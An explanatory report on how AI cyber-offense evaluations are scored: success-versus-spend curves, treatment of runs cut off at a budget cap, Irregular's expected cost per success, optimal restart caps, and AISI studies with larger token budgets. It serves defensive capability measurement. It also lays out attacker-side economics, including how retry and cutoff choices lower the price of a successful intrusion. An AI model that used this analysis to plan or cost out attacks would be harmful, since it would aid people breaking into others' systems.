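# Reporting AI Cyber Evaluation Results as Success Against Spend

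## What a cyber evaluation score measures, and the proposal to plot it against spend

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can attack computers by finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them, and moving through a network towards something valuable. AI developers run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private firms such as Irregular, which builds hacking challenges for AI models. The public usually sees the result as a success rate. That rate depends on how much the system could spend on each attempt, and since late 2025 several evaluators have argued for publishing a curve that plots success against spending.

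The systems being tested are agents, which are language models running in a loop. The model issues a command, reads what the computer returns, and chooses the next command. Software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the tools, manages the memory, and determines when the attempt ends. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than an English word. It rereads the earlier exchange at every step, so the token total grows much faster than the amount of new text, and a long attempt can use tens of millions of tokens. Developers charge by the token, so the token count can be converted into a cost.

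Most cyber evaluations use one of two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a format that comes from human hacking contests, the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute uses both because even an expert-level CTF tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across several machines. One AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's ranges contain no active defenders, so a score on them measures success in attacking a weakly protected network.

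A run is one attempt at one task. Models produce different output each time, so evaluators make several runs and report the share that succeed. They usually end unsuccessful runs with a budget cap, set in tokens, turns of the loop, hours or dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that caps keep tests affordable and comparable. For years caps did little harm, because earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added expense without improving results. AISI says new models began to make productive use of far bigger budgets in about November 2025.

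### Why a stopped run is an incomplete observation

Suppose an agent reaches its token cap on a CTF without producing the flag. The evaluator knows that the agent had not succeeded by then, but not whether another million tokens would have been enough. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The same thing happens in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end. They survived at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer they will live. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the notation for censored data to agents. If T is the point at which a run would succeed and C is the cap, the evaluator records only the smaller of the two.

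Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give an example from mathematics. They asked one model several times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing divisors, and had reached 43, when the limit cut it off. A plain success rate would count both the second and third responses as failures, although only the second contains an error that more tokens would not have repaired.

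Leaving out the unfinished runs would be no better. Jiang and colleagues point out that accuracy among completed responses is calculated over a set that changes with the budget, since mainly the quick responses finish under a tight limit. Cyber evaluators keep unfinished runs in the denominator, so their figure correctly gives the share of runs that had succeeded by the cap. Readers go wrong when they take it for the share of tasks the model can do.

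According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the medical analogy holds only if the stopping event is not itself evidence about how the run would have ended, beyond what the run had already revealed. A step limit that the evaluator fixed in advance meets this condition, but a malformed command from the model does not, and by the same reasoning neither does the agent giving up. An unfinished run is still informative, because some agents make a fatal error early and pursue a dead end until their allowance runs out. A long stretch without success therefore lowers the odds that success was close, but the evaluator can find out by how much only by letting some runs continue.

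### From logged runs to a curve

Building the curve takes a log that records, for every run, how much the agent had spent when it first succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the definition that this report uses. Let *sᵢ* be the final score of run *i*, which for a CTF is 1 if the agent captured the flag and 0 if it did not, and let *κᵢ* be the token count at which the run first reached that score. Then the run's own curve is

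*Sᵢ(t)* = *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for the model is the mean over all *N* runs:

*S(t)* = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ(t)*.

Each run counts as zero until it succeeds and as its score from then on. Five invented runs, each capped at 50 million tokens, show the procedure.

| Run (invented) | Tokens at first success | Value at 2.5M | Value at 10M | Value at 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
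| 2 | 3M | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | none by 50M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | none by 50M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The curve plots the best score so far, so it rises in steps and never falls. This is reasonable for a CTF, because a captured flag stays captured. It suits other work less well. On a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a good answer and then revise it into a worse one, which a curve of best scores doesn't show. A mean of 40% can also come from either an agent that always solves the same two tasks in five or one that solves every task 40% of the time. These are different threats, because an attacker who can retry will eventually solve every task with the second agent but only two in five with the first.

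For each row of the table, the evaluator ran the agent only once, at the highest cap, and used that run's log to determine the results at lower caps. This is the method's most practical feature because it makes separate runs at those caps unnecessary. For example, a run that succeeded after 3 million tokens would have failed at a cap of 2.5 million.

Reading several budgets from one run gives the same results as making separate runs only if the agent's behaviour at each moment depends on the past and not on what it expects to come. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, explains this condition in a review of capability metrics. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may start with a slow survey of the target, and its state at 2.5 million tokens is then a poor guide to what it would have done with only 2.5 million.

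METR is unsure how large this effect is in practice. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one measurement, from agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. It compared a standard agent with a copy that received a running count of its remaining tool calls. On one test, with a limit of 10 calls per tool, the standard agent answered 10.3% of the questions correctly and the informed copy 12.8%. With 100 calls per tool, the figures were 12.6% and 14.6%. As the limit rose, the standard agent's performance levelled off, often because it stopped with calls unused, while the informed copy kept improving.

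The gaps are only about two percentage points and come from web search rather than hacking, but the result gives evaluators a trade-off in deciding whether to tell an agent its budget. If the agent doesn't know its budget, one set of runs is enough to plot success at every level of spend, but the curve may understate what a real attacker would achieve, since an attacker with $50 to spend can tell the agent so. Telling the agent makes the test more realistic but requires a new set of runs at each budget. The choice may matter more over time. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that receive a token allowance, are told after each step how much is left, and must plan the next step to fit.

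The horizontal axis of the curves above measures spending within one run (serial spending). The same money can instead go into several independent runs (parallel spending). If a run at a given task succeeds with probability *p* within a budget of *c*, then *k* independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, for at most *kc*. With *p* at 10% and *c* at $2, ten runs give a 65% chance of success for at most $20. The formula applies to individual tasks. It gives too high a result when applied to a success rate averaged over many tasks, because the average includes tasks where *p* is zero and retries don't help.

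Tokens and dollars can also rank models differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, found that Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and spend on three of eight benchmarks when spend was measured in tokens, but on only one when it was measured in dollars. Tokens are the steadier unit for tracking progress over years because prices fall, but dollars measure what an attacker would pay.

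### Why a ranking can depend on the cap

Suppose model A solves 30% of a set of tasks with a $1 budget per task and 35% with a $100 budget, while model B solves 15% at $1 and 60% at $100. An evaluator with a $1 cap would report that A is twice as capable as B, an evaluator with a $100 cap would report that B is well ahead, and both would have measured correctly. If each model's success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of spending, the curves cross at about $5.60. A laboratory that chose a $5 cap for convenience would find the two models nearly level and would not learn how far apart they are at $100.

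METR notes that if success stops rising at a modest budget, the score at that budget gives a reader nearly all the information, so a single figure is enough. The case for plotting success against spend therefore depends on whether current agents' success is still rising at the budget caps evaluators use. Testing this requires running the agents past those caps.

### The proposal, its origin and the objections

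The demand for cost alongside accuracy began outside cybersecurity. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations of agents must control for cost, because calling a model repeatedly raises its score without any advance in design. They re-ran three elaborate published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with deliberately simple agents. Whenever a program failed the example tests, one of the simple agents asked the model again, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against cost and identifying the agents that no other agent beats on both.

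Kapoor and colleagues worried that lavish spending makes a mediocre agent look good. Cyber evaluators now have the opposite worry, that a test with too small a budget makes a dangerous agent look harmless. Kapoor and colleagues mostly plotted each agent as a single point, whereas the newer work plots one agent's results across many budgets. Irregular introduced a cost metric for hacking challenges in December 2025, which divides total spending by the number of successes, and AISI's work on curves followed in 2026.

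These evaluators make two claims, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that evaluators should report success as a function of spending, along with the protocol that produced it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that if the curve is still rising at the cap, the result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Readers can't apply this rule without the curve or at least the cap, and the cap is often missing. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

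The second claim concerns budgets that no evaluator has tried. A criminal group or a state may be willing to spend far more on one operation than a laboratory spends on one run, and the risk depends on what the agent would do with that larger budget. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for tying the cutoff to the attackers' resources, because failing to solve a task after spending $10,000 is a different finding from abandoning it after $2. If a laboratory cannot afford the attacker's budget, AISI suggests that evaluators may have to extend the measured curve beyond its last point. The extended part of the curve is a forecast and needs more support than the measured results.

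Expense is the main objection to the first claim. In the invented table above, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would have limited the five runs to 10.4 million tokens in total. The cap of 50 million brings the total to 123.4 million, of which 100 million go to the two runs that never succeed, so most of the tokens added by the higher cap are spent on runs that still fail. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring compute costs are already squeezing the people who test the most advanced models.

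AISI itself uses a low cap to track progress over time. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the institute limits this test to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over the years, and that the limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that no horizon can be calculated. This is a fair reason to keep a fixed cap, but not to publish only the capped result. The score at 2.5 million tokens can also be read from a longer run, provided again that the agent did not know its allowance, so any laboratory that can pay for longer runs can publish the full curve and still continue the old series.

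The objection to the second claim is that a projection can mislead, as the invented models show. Between $1 and $100, model B gains 22.5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued to $10,000, model B would solve 105% of the tasks. The real curve must bend before then, but the two measured points don't show where. A projection can equally be too low. A curve can flatten because the scaffold hit a limit on turns or time, as McFadyen and colleagues warn, and an attacker with a better scaffold would not hit that limit. AISI lists whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones at all as an open question.

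## Expected cost per success: Irregular's metric

Irregular's metric, expected cost per success, is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Irregular published the proposal on 18 December 2025. The metric gives the average cost of one success, whereas a success-versus-spend curve gives the chance of success at a given spend.

Irregular argues that an attacker may be able to afford a 1% success rate. If each run costs $1, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $100 on average to succeed once, and many attackers have that much. Evaluators usually make a few dozen or a hundred runs, and a reader who sees one success in a hundred tends to conclude that the model can barely do the task. Irregular traces this mistake to human tests, in which repeated failure often means that a person lacks the skill, whereas a model may have the skill and succeed only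 occasionally.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had defined the same ratio eight months earlier, as the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success, and used it to compare language models on mathematics and knowledge questions. The paper also included a human expert among the options, so its results show where hiring a person is still cheaper. Irregular applied the ratio to hacking, where a failed attempt often costs the attacker only the price of the tokens, and recommended reporting it in addition to the success rate.

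Irregular gives results for a state-of-the-art model on two challenges. One involves a misused cryptographic scheme. In the other, the agent has to move from machine to machine through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Mean cost per run | Mean cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
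| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. The prices are less certain than they look, because Irregular does not give the number of runs. One success in 24 runs would produce a rate of 4.16%. If that was the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the price of a success could be from about $190 to $38,000. Reports of cost per success should therefore include the number of successes.

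### What repeated attempts buy

The formula for a single task follows from one observation. Let *p* be the probability that a run succeeds and *c* the mean cost of a run. The attacker pays *c* for the first run and, with probability 1 − *p*, is back at the start. The expected total *E* therefore satisfies

*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*p*.

This is an average over attackers who never run out of money. An attacker with a fixed budget *B* can afford about *B*/*c* runs. Putting that number into the earlier formula for independent runs gives the chance of at least one success:

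1 − (1 − *p*)^(*B*/*c*).

With *p* at 1% and *c* at $1, a budget of $100 gives a 63% chance of success. A 50% chance takes about $69, and a 95% chance takes about $300. Whenever *p* is small, a budget equal to the expected cost gives roughly a 63% chance, and three times that budget gives about 95%. Taking the published rates for Irregular's two challenges at face value, a 95% chance would cost about $670 for one and $2,800 for the other.

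Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. This assumption is sometimes good and sometimes badly wrong, and *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a study by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, includes an example of each. Three models attacked ten websites modelled on real security failures, and all three solved the same nine. Six of the nine cost under $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

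One of the more expensive sites had left a folder called "uploads" open to the internet. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try, and failed when the list didn't include that word. Each run produced a new list, so retrying helped. On this site and two others, the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. Wiz Research and Irregular estimate that four or five runs will probably find the flag. This is consistent with the retry formula, which gives five runs an 83% chance of finding it at a 30% success rate and a 99% chance at 60%.

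The unsolved site required a search of public code repositories for leaked passwords, which no agent tried in any run. If every run misses the same necessary step, more runs will not help, and a formula that treats runs as independent will wrongly predict an eventual success.

### When no run succeeds

When a model has no successes, the calculation divides by zero. Erol and colleagues set the cost to infinity in this case, to indicate that the task is beyond the model. Irregular also treats zero successes as a likely limit of capability, and any success rate above zero as a question of price. However, it notes in a footnote that evaluators could estimate a confidence interval for the unsolved challenges.

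That interval matters because a sample of ordinary size cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a low one. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). A model that fails all of 100 runs may still have a true success rate near 3%, which is higher than the 1.7% at which Irregular considers the cryptography challenge practically solved. A model with a true rate of 1.7% would fail all 100 runs about 18% of the time.

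The rule also gives a lower bound on the cost per success. If the success rate can be as high as 3/*n*, the cost per success can be as low as *nc*/3, a third of what the evaluator spent before stopping. A hundred failed runs at $1 each show only that a success probably costs more than $33. If the runs had cost $100 each, the bound would be about $3,300. So a report that a model never solved a task means little unless it states how much the evaluator spent. Irregular wants that figure to include spending on tools and human assistance for the model. The bound applies only to runs with the same cap, since a longer run might succeed where shorter ones failed.

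### How the cap changes the price

Raising the cap increases both the success rate and the cost of a run, so the cost per success can rise or fall. On Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, and the table implies that failed runs cost about $42, because Irregular let the agent continue for up to 1,000 turns (the limit on the cryptography challenge was 100). Stopping every run at $10 would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to at most about $240, provided that all the successes came before that point, as they must have if there was only one. In that case, about three quarters of the $965 was spent on continuing runs past $10 that failed anyway.

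In March 2026, AISI and Irregular calculated cost per success at a range of caps, using difficult challenges from their private collections. In both sets, cost per success fell and then rose as the cap increased. When the cap is very low, hardly any runs succeed, so the cost of many failures is divided among few successes. A very high cap mostly adds spending on runs that will fail anyway. AISI cautions that the samples were too small for precise success rates, so the cap with the lowest cost per success is also uncertain.

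Raising a token cap can sharply lower the expected cost per success. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which is not about hacking, a model capped at 115,000 output tokens succeeded in only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With the cap doubled, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs on a single machine. Doubling the cap also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen across the set-ups tested.

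The lowest point has an exact description. Let *S(t)* be the success-versus-spend curve for one task, with *t* now in dollars, and let *C* be the cap. A run spends its next dollar only if it has not yet succeeded, so its mean cost is the integral of 1 − *S(t)* from 0 to *C*. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost per success:

*M(C)* = [∫ (1 − *S(t)*) d*t*] / *S(C)*, with the integral from 0 to *C*.

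Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, study this formula for any random process that someone restarts at a fixed interval. Raising the cap slightly adds 1 − *S(C)* in cost for each extra dollar allowed, and *S′(C)* in successes. The price keeps falling as long as those additions bring more successes per dollar than the average so far. At the minimum the two are equal:

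*S′(C)* / (1 − *S(C)*) = *S(C)* / ∫ (1 − *S(t)*) d*t* = 1/*M(C)*.

The left-hand side is the chance, per further dollar, that a run still in progress will succeed. The middle term is the average number of successes per dollar from starting new runs. An attacker who wants the cheapest success should therefore abandon a run when its chance of success per further dollar falls to that average. In an invented task that illustrates this rule, no run succeeds within the first dollar, and successes are then spread evenly between the caps listed.

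| Cap (invented) | Success rate | Mean cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2% | $1.99 | $100 |
| $5 | 12% | $4.78 | $40 |
| $10 | 20% | $8.98 | $45 |
| $20 | 25% | $16.73 | $67 |
| $50 | 28% | $38.78 | $139 |

A new run capped at $5 gives about a 2.5 percentage point chance of success per dollar. A run nearing $5 without success has a 3.8% chance per additional dollar, so it is worth continuing. Just past $5, that chance is 1.8%, so a new run is a better use of the money.

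If a run's chance of succeeding with the next dollar stayed constant, the cap would not affect the expected cost per success, and Eliazar and Reuveni prove that this is the only such case. They also note that restarting at random intervals never has a lower average cost than using the best fixed cap. An attacker who monitors the agent's output might still do better by stopping runs that have gone wrong.

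A real attacker facing a new target does not know *S(t)*. In *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, Lorenz (2017) warns that restarting at a badly chosen cutoff can take far longer than never restarting. He also describes a schedule, due to Michael Luby and colleagues, that requires no knowledge of the task and raises the cutoff slowly from run to run. Its expected runtime exceeds the optimum by only a logarithmic factor. An attacker would thus pay somewhat more than the minimum price in practice, but not absurdly more.

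AISI suggests that evaluators use the dip to choose a cap, so that they can estimate capability without overspending. That is sound if the attacker can retry. On the invented task, $50 buys ten runs with a $5 cap and a 72% chance of success, against 28% for a single run with a $50 cap. But a laboratory that adopted the $5 cap and published only the success rate would report 12%, less than half the success rate of the $50 run that an attacker with only one attempt would choose.

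### Which attackers the metric fits

Irregular limits the metric to non-government groups with modest resources that attack many systems and do not need to succeed against any particular one. They lose little by failing, because investigators have trouble identifying who was responsible and a failed attempt can leave the target unchanged and open to another. The defender has to pick out real attacks from a mass of harmless traffic and failed attempts, and thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack. These attackers can afford an operation at $100 or even $1,000, and the cost of trying again may be the only barrier left.

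The opposite case is a skilled team, often working for a state, that wants to enter one well-defended system. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then close the route, and may also have legal or political consequences. Irregular accepts that for such a team, the chance of succeeding within a few attempts can matter more than cost.

Extending the retry formula shows how much the two cases differ. Suppose each failed run has a probability *d* of closing the route for good. The chance of ever getting in is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), however much money the attacker has. Consider one agent that succeeds in 1% of runs at $1 each and a second that succeeds in 50% of runs at $50 each. Both have an expected cost per success of $100, but if *d* is 10%, the first gets in 9% of the time and the second 91%.

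Most attacks lie between these cases, and the number of attempts roughly indicates where. Wiz Research and Irregular judged that four or five runs were unlikely to set off alarms. Irregular's cryptography challenge would take 59 runs on average, and an attacker who made that many against one company's live system would depend much more on the defenders not noticing. The same runs would attract less notice if they were spread over 59 companies with the same flaw.

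### Whose costs, at what prices

Even for an attacker who can retry freely, the dollar figure depends on the evaluator's set-up. Irregular points out that a capable group may have invested in better tools and pay less per attempt, while an amateur who cannot reproduce the evaluator's scaffold would pay more. It proposes adding a safety margin for such differences but doesn't say how large. The metric also omits what an attacker spends outside the runs. Wiz Research and Irregular list the costs of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a human operator. Fortune (2026) reported their result as under $50 in model costs, which excludes all of those items, for work that would cost close to $100,000 if people did it.

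The cost per success also falls over time. Irregular gives the hypothetical example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and $50 a year later, and recommends either repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts alongside dollar costs. Token counts correct for cheaper tokens but not for better models, which may need fewer tokens or succeed more often. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the combined effect cuts the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. After a year, Irregular's $965 challenge would cost about $107 at the slowest rate and about $1 at the fastest. Nobody has shown that the cost of hacking falls at those rates, but even the slowest would make a published price out of date within months.

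Test environments are a further source of error, since most lack the defences and clutter of a live network. Wiz and Irregular measured part of this effect by giving the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without naming a target. The agents jumped between sites and tested each one superficially. They solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Each success still cost between $1 and $10, so the added realism did not change the conclusion for these tasks. But multiplying a laboratory cost by 2.5 would not have predicted a failure that Wiz Research and Irregular describe from a real incident. An agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the intruder had got in. It had started from three folders that an earlier scan had found, and never looked beyond them. A human investigator ran a wider scan and found the entry point in about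 five minutes.

### What a single price leaves out

Anyone who has the curve *S(t)* for a task can use the formula for *M(C)* to calculate the cost per success at every cap, but a reader who has only a single cost per success can't work out the curve. At $100 per success, the agent might succeed in one in a hundred cheap runs or in every second expensive run. The reader also can't tell whether success was still rising when the evaluator stopped the runs.

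An average also doesn't show the risk of a very large bill. According to *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020), restarting can lower the mean while making extreme totals much more likely. For example, if an agent solves a task for $1 in a fifth of its runs and for $10 in the rest, an attacker who lets every run finish pays $8.20 on average and never more than $10. An attacker who restarts any run still unfinished at $1 pays only $5 on average, but has an 11% chance of spending more than $10. The average matters most to a criminal with hundreds of targets, but someone with $10 and one target would do better to let the run finish.

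Expected cost per success is most useful for comparing models. It can show, for example, that an older or smaller model gives an attacker better value for money, or that a new model does the same work for a hundredth of the cost. METR observes that a cost figure would capture all the progress between generations if each new model reached every score at the same fraction of its predecessor's cost, but it sees some reason to think that new models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. If only the new model can solve a task, there is no earlier cost to compare. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved more of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 did, and at a lower cost per success. It gives neither the costs nor the caps, so readers cannot tell how much cheaper the old attacks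 became or what the newly solved ones cost.

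## UK AI Security Institute tests with larger token budgets

A cap distorts a result most when it stops an agent that is still making progress. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular checked for this by running agents far past the usual limits. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

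A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent has to condense its history to use so large a budget. AISI supplied a compaction tool for this, and Irregular used a similar approach. Success kept rising in both sets of tests. The newer models productively used 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allow, while the older models gained less.

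In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Those budgets are 4.6 doublings apart, so on a logarithmic trend each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take a further 50 million tokens per run.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That figure counts a task solved in one run out of ten the same as a task solved in every run. AISI researchers analysed 71 tasks a few months later, and 8% of a suite that size is about six tasks. McFadyen and colleagues list the March study as using ten runs per task. If a model fails all ten runs at 10 million tokens, its true success rate at that cap could still be as high as 26%, so an attacker might solve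 some of these tasks by retrying with the smaller budget.

AISI says its samples were large enough to show that budgets matter but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that more runs could move the curves and their plateaus. It also can't say how much of the improvement comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Models with the same type of scaffold gained different amounts, which suggests that the model matters. But compaction makes the two effects hard to separate, because a scaffold can preserve only what the summary keeps, and an older model may do worse with more tokens just because it writes or uses summaries badly.

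The March results also covered only hacking. AISI noted that METR's work, by contrast, suggested larger budgets may not keep improving performance on some software engineering tasks.

### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, took up the wider question in June 2026. Their main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive versions each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models attempted five benchmarks outside hacking:

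- TerminalBench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which sets programming problems from real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which asks expert-level questions from many academic fields
- HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians

McFadyen and colleagues then added data that AISI had already collected from ten models on 71 CTFs and from five models on The Last Ones. This brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted all seven. Each model made five runs per task, except on the five main benchmarks, where it made five runs with feedback on its answers and five without.

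The protocol combined three simple techniques, including a high token cap and compaction. The cap was between 5 and 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks and 50 million on the CTFs. For compaction in the main experiment, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens. Even the 50 million cap allows less work than it seems to, because an agent that rereads 130,000 tokens at every step reaches it in fewer than 400 steps.

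The third technique was repeated submission. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and after each wrong one it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something different. Agents sometimes fell into loops, so a second model compared their recent submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row were effectively the same.

The table shows the average improvement on each main benchmark when the token budget rises from the level evaluators usually allow to the study's cap. Where published budgets vary, the largest is used as the starting point. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the study raised the budget much further on some benchmarks than on others.

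| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Judging by the rescaled figures, TerminalBench scores could still rise with a larger budget, although McFadyen and colleagues group it with SWE-Bench Pro as a benchmark with little left to gain. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because its cap was barely above the usual budget, and over that short range its curve was nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

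HealthBench really was flat. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and several hundred times that amount added almost nothing.

The SWE-Bench Pro result is harder to interpret, because few runs lasted long enough to use the larger budget. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% reached the cap. With feedback, fewer than 1% reached it. Raising the cap can't help a run that ends before reaching it, so the flat curve shows that these agents stopped producing new answers under this scaffold. A scaffold that pushed them to try a different approach might have produced a different curve. Budget does matter on software tasks when the cap is lower. AISI reports that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

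### How little it takes to count as still rising

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test to decide whether a curve has reached a plateau. They take the gain in the second half of the budget and rescale it to a tenfold increase. With *S(t)* as the success-versus-spend curve in percentage points and *C* as the cap, the rate of improvement is

*g* = [*S(C)* − *S(C/2)*] / log₁₀ 2.

They call the remaining growth weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as still rising if it gained more than about 0.3 percentage points between half the cap and the cap.

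All ten models' scores on the CTFs were still rising at 50 million tokens. Every model's score on TerminalBench was also still rising. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and The Last Ones, where two of five models' scores had levelled off.

The unanimous CTF result is less impressive than it sounds because the threshold is low. Five runs on each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, so each success adds 0.28 percentage points to the success rate. If one run first succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens, *g* would be 0.94, just under the threshold. Two such runs would give 1.9, enough for the model to count as still rising. The test detects whether the success rate was still rising near the cap, but a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a higher cap also needs to know how much it was rising.

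McFadyen and colleagues used the full curves to measure how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in budget once it had begun to solve tasks. On the CTFs, ranking the models by this gain gave almost the same order as ranking them by release date (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement). This supports AISI's March finding with more models, but the two studies are not independent because the CTF data came from the same institute and overlapping tests.

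Larger token caps don't always change how models compare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched models that anyone can download with closed models that had similar scores. At 2.5 million tokens per run, the downloadable GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI repeated the comparison at 50 million tokens with a larger set of tasks, and each model kept the same match. The smaller budget was enough to match the models, even though it understated what all of them could do.

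### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks that earlier ones could not, succeeds in more of its runs, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them. This part of the study includes the CTFs but not The Last Ones, which is a single task.

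Between the oldest model tested on the CTFs (April 2025) and the newest (April 2026), the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points, with larger gains on harder tasks. On tasks of average difficulty that were within reach, the estimated success rate rose by about 22 points, and the output tokens needed fell to about a quarter of the earlier number.

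Newer models also solve harder tasks, which could hide some of their efficiency gains or distort the comparison in other ways. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the efficiency estimate on the 27 CTFs that all ten models could solve. On these, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest.

Across all the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress comes mainly from reach and reliability, and less from efficiency. Token use did not change significantly on FrontierMath and HLE, which fits that conclusion. Hacking fits it less well, because the CTFs showed the largest efficiency gain of the six benchmarks in this analysis. Defenders should expect old attacks to become cheaper while new ones become possible. However, the cost of an attack may fall by less than the number of output tokens does, because the attacker also pays for the agent to reread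 its earlier work.

The study's measure of reach is stricter than an attacker's would be, because it requires at least two successes in five runs. An agent that solves a task in 10% of its runs has only an 8% chance of meeting that requirement, so the study would usually place the task outside the agent's reach. By Irregular's reasoning, an attacker who can retry cheaply would consider the task solved. The two-run rule prevents a single lucky success from inflating the estimate, but it also excludes the rare successes that cost per success was designed to count.

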